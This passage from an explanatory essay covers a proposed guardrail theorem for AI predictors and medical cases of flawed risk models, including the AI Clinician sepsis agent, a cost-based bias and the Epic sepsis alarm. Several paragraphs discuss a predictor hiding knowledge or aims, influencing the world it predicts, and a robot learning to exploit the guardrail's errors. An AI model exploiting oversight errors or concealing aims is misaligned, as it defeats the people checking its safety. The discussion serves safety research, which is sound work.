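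The guardrail in that code compares the estimated probability of harm, p, if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It estimates p by averaging over theories, weighted by the posterior, and no longer looks for the worst plausible theory. It withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set limit or more.

This measure is very sensitive to small risks. Suppose the delivery robot has a 0.01% chance of hurting someone if it waits and 0.66% if it takes the ramp. Taking the ramp multiplies the odds of harm by 66. In a situation that is already dangerous, an action that raises the risk from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by only 1.7. A guardrail that blocks any action that at least doubles the odds would stop the first action and allow the second, although the second adds about 15 times as much risk.

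The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. Urgent medical care would be one such case.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of some chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At every step of training,

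chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a billion.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking both are small. The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either in practice.

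The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Independence is doubtful because a network that underestimates the danger of flattery in one conversation will probably do so in others. If a single flaw found in 1% of predictors caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%.

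They answer that widespread errors tend to increase the training loss, while errors small enough to leave the loss low would cause harm only if they fell in exactly the wrong places. They accept that the argument weakens if harmful errors have little effect on the loss. Whether they do seems to be the main question for experiments to settle. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

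C should be small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The paper also gives a simpler result that does not depend on C being small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. This result does not rule out harm from a dangerous predictor partway through training.

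### What the theorem leaves out

The 2024 bounds concern the true probability of harm, while the 2026 theorem measures harm by the posterior. If there is oil on the ramp but the posterior probability of oil is 1%, a predictor that reports 1% is honest, and the resulting collisions don't count against it under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the dangers. They also have to assume that many answers that each pass the guardrail don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

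The true theory still needs a prior above zero. One defense of this assumption is that the theories can be programs of any length, which covers every known scientific model. A correct theory is therefore likely to be among them, but its prior may be tiny.

The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, hostile queries, honest mistakes, and agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats most of these limits, but also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but the guardrail still involves a trade-off, because a stricter limit withholds more harmless answers.

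One objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the results of the system's answers never enter the training run that produced it. Developers may add those results to the data for a later version, but they must not choose between versions by how well each one performed in use. Companies could find that rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the versions that customers like.

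Another objection is that a predictor may know things that its answers don't reveal. The design makes the predictor explain its estimates in ordinary language, and training penalises explanations that don't fit together. According to a summary in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* of a talk by Bengio, such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The paper accepts that some knowledge may never be expressed in words, but argues that a hidden aim would still have to produce the coordinated errors that the theorem makes unlikely.

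An honest predictor can still make mistakes that another system exploits. If the delivery robot learned by trial and error with this predictor as its guardrail, it would earn reward for any fast route whose risk the predictor underestimated. The theorem limits the chance that the predictor's errors form a harmful pattern, but the robot's training would search for the remaining errors.

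## Evidence from medicine

Hospitals already use computer estimates of risk to decide who gets care, and researchers have studied several that went wrong. One program predicted patients' spending when it should have predicted how ill they were. Another, a sepsis alarm, predicted sepsis poorly. Even a correct estimate can hurt patients if doctors use it to withhold a treatment that would have helped. Researchers have also built a well-known reinforcement-learning system for medicine, which they had to evaluate without using it to treat anyone.

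### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs and often kills. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that squeeze the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they vary widely in the doses they give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an agent to choose the doses, using records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They set up the problem like this:

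- **State:** They described each patient by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, in blocks of four hours. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients.
- **Action:** Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 combinations.
- **Reward:** The agent received +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
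- **Learning:** The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, leaving out any move they saw fewer than five times. They then calculated the policy with the highest expected return, using γ = 0.99.

A death is hard to misrecord, so this reward is much closer to real harm than a bumper sensor is, although it ignores disability among survivors. The harder problem was finding out whether the policy worked. The researchers used importance sampling, which reweights past patients so that those whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done count most. A patient's weight is the product, over all time steps, of

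(agent's probability of the treatment given) / (doctors' probability of it)

If the researchers had assumed that the agent always takes its recommended action, any patient whose doctor chose differently even once would have had a weight of zero. They instead assumed that the agent takes that action 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, one different choice still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal.

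The team built 500 versions of the agent, picked the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the agent's had 84.5. The agent recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

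The agent's score of 84.5 is suspiciously high. If a patient's record lasts about 14 steps, a score of 56.9 corresponds to about 17% of patients dying, close to the 16.4% who actually died in those hospitals. A score of 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%, so better doses of two treatments would have to prevent about nine deaths in ten.

### Why the evaluation was unreliable

Five months before the AI Clinician paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described how such scores can mislead. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote it. The team trained a similar policy on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the treatment it recommended at every step. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13.

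With one version of importance sampling, the policy that scored best was never to give either drug. To see how this can happen, suppose 500 mildly ill patients get no drugs and 5% of them die, while 500 severely ill patients get drugs and 30% of them die. The estimator judges the policy of never treating using only the untreated patients, all of whom are mildly ill, so it predicts 5% mortality, compared with 17.5% under the doctors' treatment.

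Gottesman and colleagues also explained why mortality can be lowest when doctors give the doses a policy recommends. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, so when a policy recommends a low dose, patients who received about that much tend to do well, even if the recommendation is bad.

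In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that never treating patients had scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models. They also suspected that an agent could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients, because those patients' deaths would then hardly count against it.

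They tried to re-create the agent using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during many hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They blamed this partly on the reward, which depended only on long-term survival. They added that averaging data over four-hour blocks can hide a crisis. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and vasopressors restore it within one block, the record may show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressors, which could teach an agent to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

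Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the estimate for never treating used only the healthiest patients, but denied that this favoured the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, using data from fewer than a third as many patients, and that one patient proves little. They also defended the reward, because trials have shown that treatments can improve blood pressure or urine output and still worsen survival.

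The reply is convincing about the re-creation and the reward, but less convincing about the score. The few patients whose doctors agreed with the agent throughout can be unusual even if the agent treats people aggressively. Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their model put the death rate under the doctors' treatment at 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. That check is weak evidence about treatments that doctors seldom chose, and in about a third of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the treatment the agent recommended. The agent had a reasonable target, but nobody could reliably estimate how many patients would survive if doctors followed its recommendations.

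Before Jeter and colleagues published their critique, three of the AI Clinician's developers had helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which advises readers to ask how many patients an estimate really depends on. It concludes that records are better suited to refining existing treatments than to discovering new ones. The usual scores can't show whether an agent follows clinical principles, so *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's measurements and checking whether the agent responds as clinical guidelines require.

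### Tests with doctors

Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was far from ready for clinical use. In 2018, Imperial BRC, a research centre that supported the work, said the next step was a trial in UK hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation. Off-duty doctors reviewed the agent's advice on batches of patient data, and nobody used the advice for treatment.

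The follow-up study was meant to run the agent at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study, *AI Clinician XP2*, as not yet enrolling. Another listing, retrieved in June 2026, gives its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. The registry still listed only a plan for the large randomised trial that would follow and show whether the agent saves lives.

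Using the agent outside intensive care would be even harder. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes an attempt to apply the method in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

A newer experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), shows how doctors handle advice from a different sepsis model. The researchers first scored the model on 6,928 past patients, again with importance sampling. Overall, its policy did better than the treating doctors'. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it appeared to do worse, though that comparison was uncertain. The model's advantage was clearly smaller for these patients than for the rest.

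The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care doctors up to six difficult written cases each. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| Decision | Share of best-rated treatments |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Doctors shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Doctors shown treatments to avoid | 42.9% |
| Always following the one recommendation | 31.8% |

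The gain from 47.1% to 56.3% could have been due to chance. But doctors who saw a recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a dose next to the recommended one, and these adjusted doses were usually better than doses further away. Evaluating the model alone or counting how often doctors accepted its advice would not have shown this.

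### Predicting spending instead of illness

Many US health systems use algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of these algorithms in 2019. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

Cost also depends on whether people can get care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $7,000. A perfect cost prediction ranks the second patient lower, and that patient would have to be considerably sicker to get the same score as the first.

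At the score that led to automatic referral for extra help, Black patients in the study had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. Checking its accuracy would therefore have revealed no problem. The fault was in the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias and suggests asking whether the predicted quantity is a fair measure of patients' health or needs.

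Developers can fix much of the problem by changing the label. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts that Obermeyer and colleagues later produced a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, and notes that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one.

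A better label can still miss illness. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic's patient-record software, which many US hospitals use, includes a model that estimates which patients are developing sepsis and can alert staff. The model's accuracy is often given as an AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

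Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. When Wong and colleagues tested the model independently at the University of Michigan in 2021, they measured 0.63. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, if 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, staff would get correct alarms for 23 of them, no alarm for 47, and false alarms for about 170 other patients.

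*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from independent evaluations elsewhere that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Unlike the spending algorithm, this model was designed to predict the right outcome, but its risk estimates were poor in many of the hospitals that tested it.

Part of the variation may arise because the first version of Epic's model gave each measurement the same weight in every hospital, as described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients using an international consensus definition of sepsis.

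The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Staff got many alarms, and most were still false. This is hard to avoid when few patients have the disease. If 30 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces 24 correct alarms and 97 false ones.

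A good AUC may also overstate how useful the alarm is. Many studies calculate it from only each patient's highest score during a stay, so a score that peaked after doctors had diagnosed sepsis and started treatment counts as much as an early warning.

### Accurate predictions that lead to worse treatment

A hospital can accurately predict the right outcome and still harm patients by acting on the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, so the hospital withholds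 radiotherapy from them, even though their tumours respond better to it and they would have benefited.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% survive with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learns survival rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

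| | Predicted survival | Real survival when everyone was treated | Real survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC rises even though twenty more patients die within six months. The model had already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and more of them now die, so its ranking looks better. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

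Conversely, a model that helps patients can have a lower AUC once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 100 patients have a 10% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 30% risk, and none receive preventive treatment. If doctors then give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, 15 fewer people have heart attacks. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 10% and 15%.

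In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that patients could be harmed while AUC rose, even when the treatment didn't work much better for one group than the other. But the direction of the change in AUC isn't enough to diagnose harm. If nobody had received radiotherapy before, and doctors began giving it to patients with a good outlook and it helped them, a rising AUC would reflect those patients' better outcomes.

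### Calibration after deployment

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Calibration also worsens in the heart-attack example, because doctors have prevented half of the attacks that the model correctly predicted. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore result from either harm or benefit.

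Good calibration is a bad sign if the hospital hoped the model would improve outcomes. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if, for each group of patients, one of two things is true:

- doctors treat the group as they did before;
- the change in treatment makes no difference to the group's outcomes.

If a model predicts that 30% of high-risk patients will have a heart attack, and 30% still do after doctors start using it, the model hasn't helped those patients.

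The theorem covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, a fixed threshold, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. With more features, a treatment could help some patients with the same score and hurt others equally, leaving their average outcome unchanged. Calibration would then look perfect even though the model had changed which patients survived.

Retraining can also hide the harm. If the radiotherapy hospital updates its model on the new data, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That prediction will be well calibrated for current practice, and it will seem to justify withholding radiotherapy. The new data won't show that 40% of these patients used to survive with the treatment.

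van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance. They would rather have developers predict outcomes under each treatment, so that a doctor can compare survival with and without radiotherapy. In the example, such a model would give patients with fast-growing tumours 40% and 20%, and the hospital could see that they had the most to gain.

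They also suggest that the poor results Wong and colleagues found for the Epic alarm might partly reflect successful treatment. Suppose the alarm flagged 60 of 100 patients who were about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevented it in 40 of those 60. Only 60 cases would remain, 20 of them flagged, so the alarm would appear to catch 33%. This is possible in principle, but to explain the whole result, treatment would have to prevent two thirds of the flagged cases, which seems far too many.

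### Trials of risk models

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors but not others, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. Such a trial tests the model's predictions together with what doctors do in response.

The strongest results for a sepsis alarm come from a large, non-randomised study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five sites affiliated with Johns Hopkins Medicine. Scientific American reported that staff used TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Differences between patients or wards could explain some of that gap, since a well-staffed ward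 may both answer alerts faster and give better care.

A smaller randomised trial shows that following procedure more closely doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. Clinical Trials Arena describes a tool that gives doctors feedback on whether they are following SEP-1, a standard US protocol for sepsis care. Doctors who had the tool complied 82.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for those without it, but 30-day mortality did not differ significantly. With only 301 patients, the trial may have been too small to detect a worthwhile reduction in deaths. A hospital that used compliance as its measure of harm would still have counted the tool as a clear success.

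At least one risk model has reduced deaths in a randomised trial. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a program in Taiwan that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. In the intervention group, doctors received a warning when the program rated a patient as high-risk, and could order more tests or closer care.

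Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The benefit was concentrated among patients the program had rated as high-risk, as we would expect if the warnings caused it. The confidence interval for the overall effect ran from a 1% to a 30% reduction in the death rate, so the true benefit could be very small or considerable.
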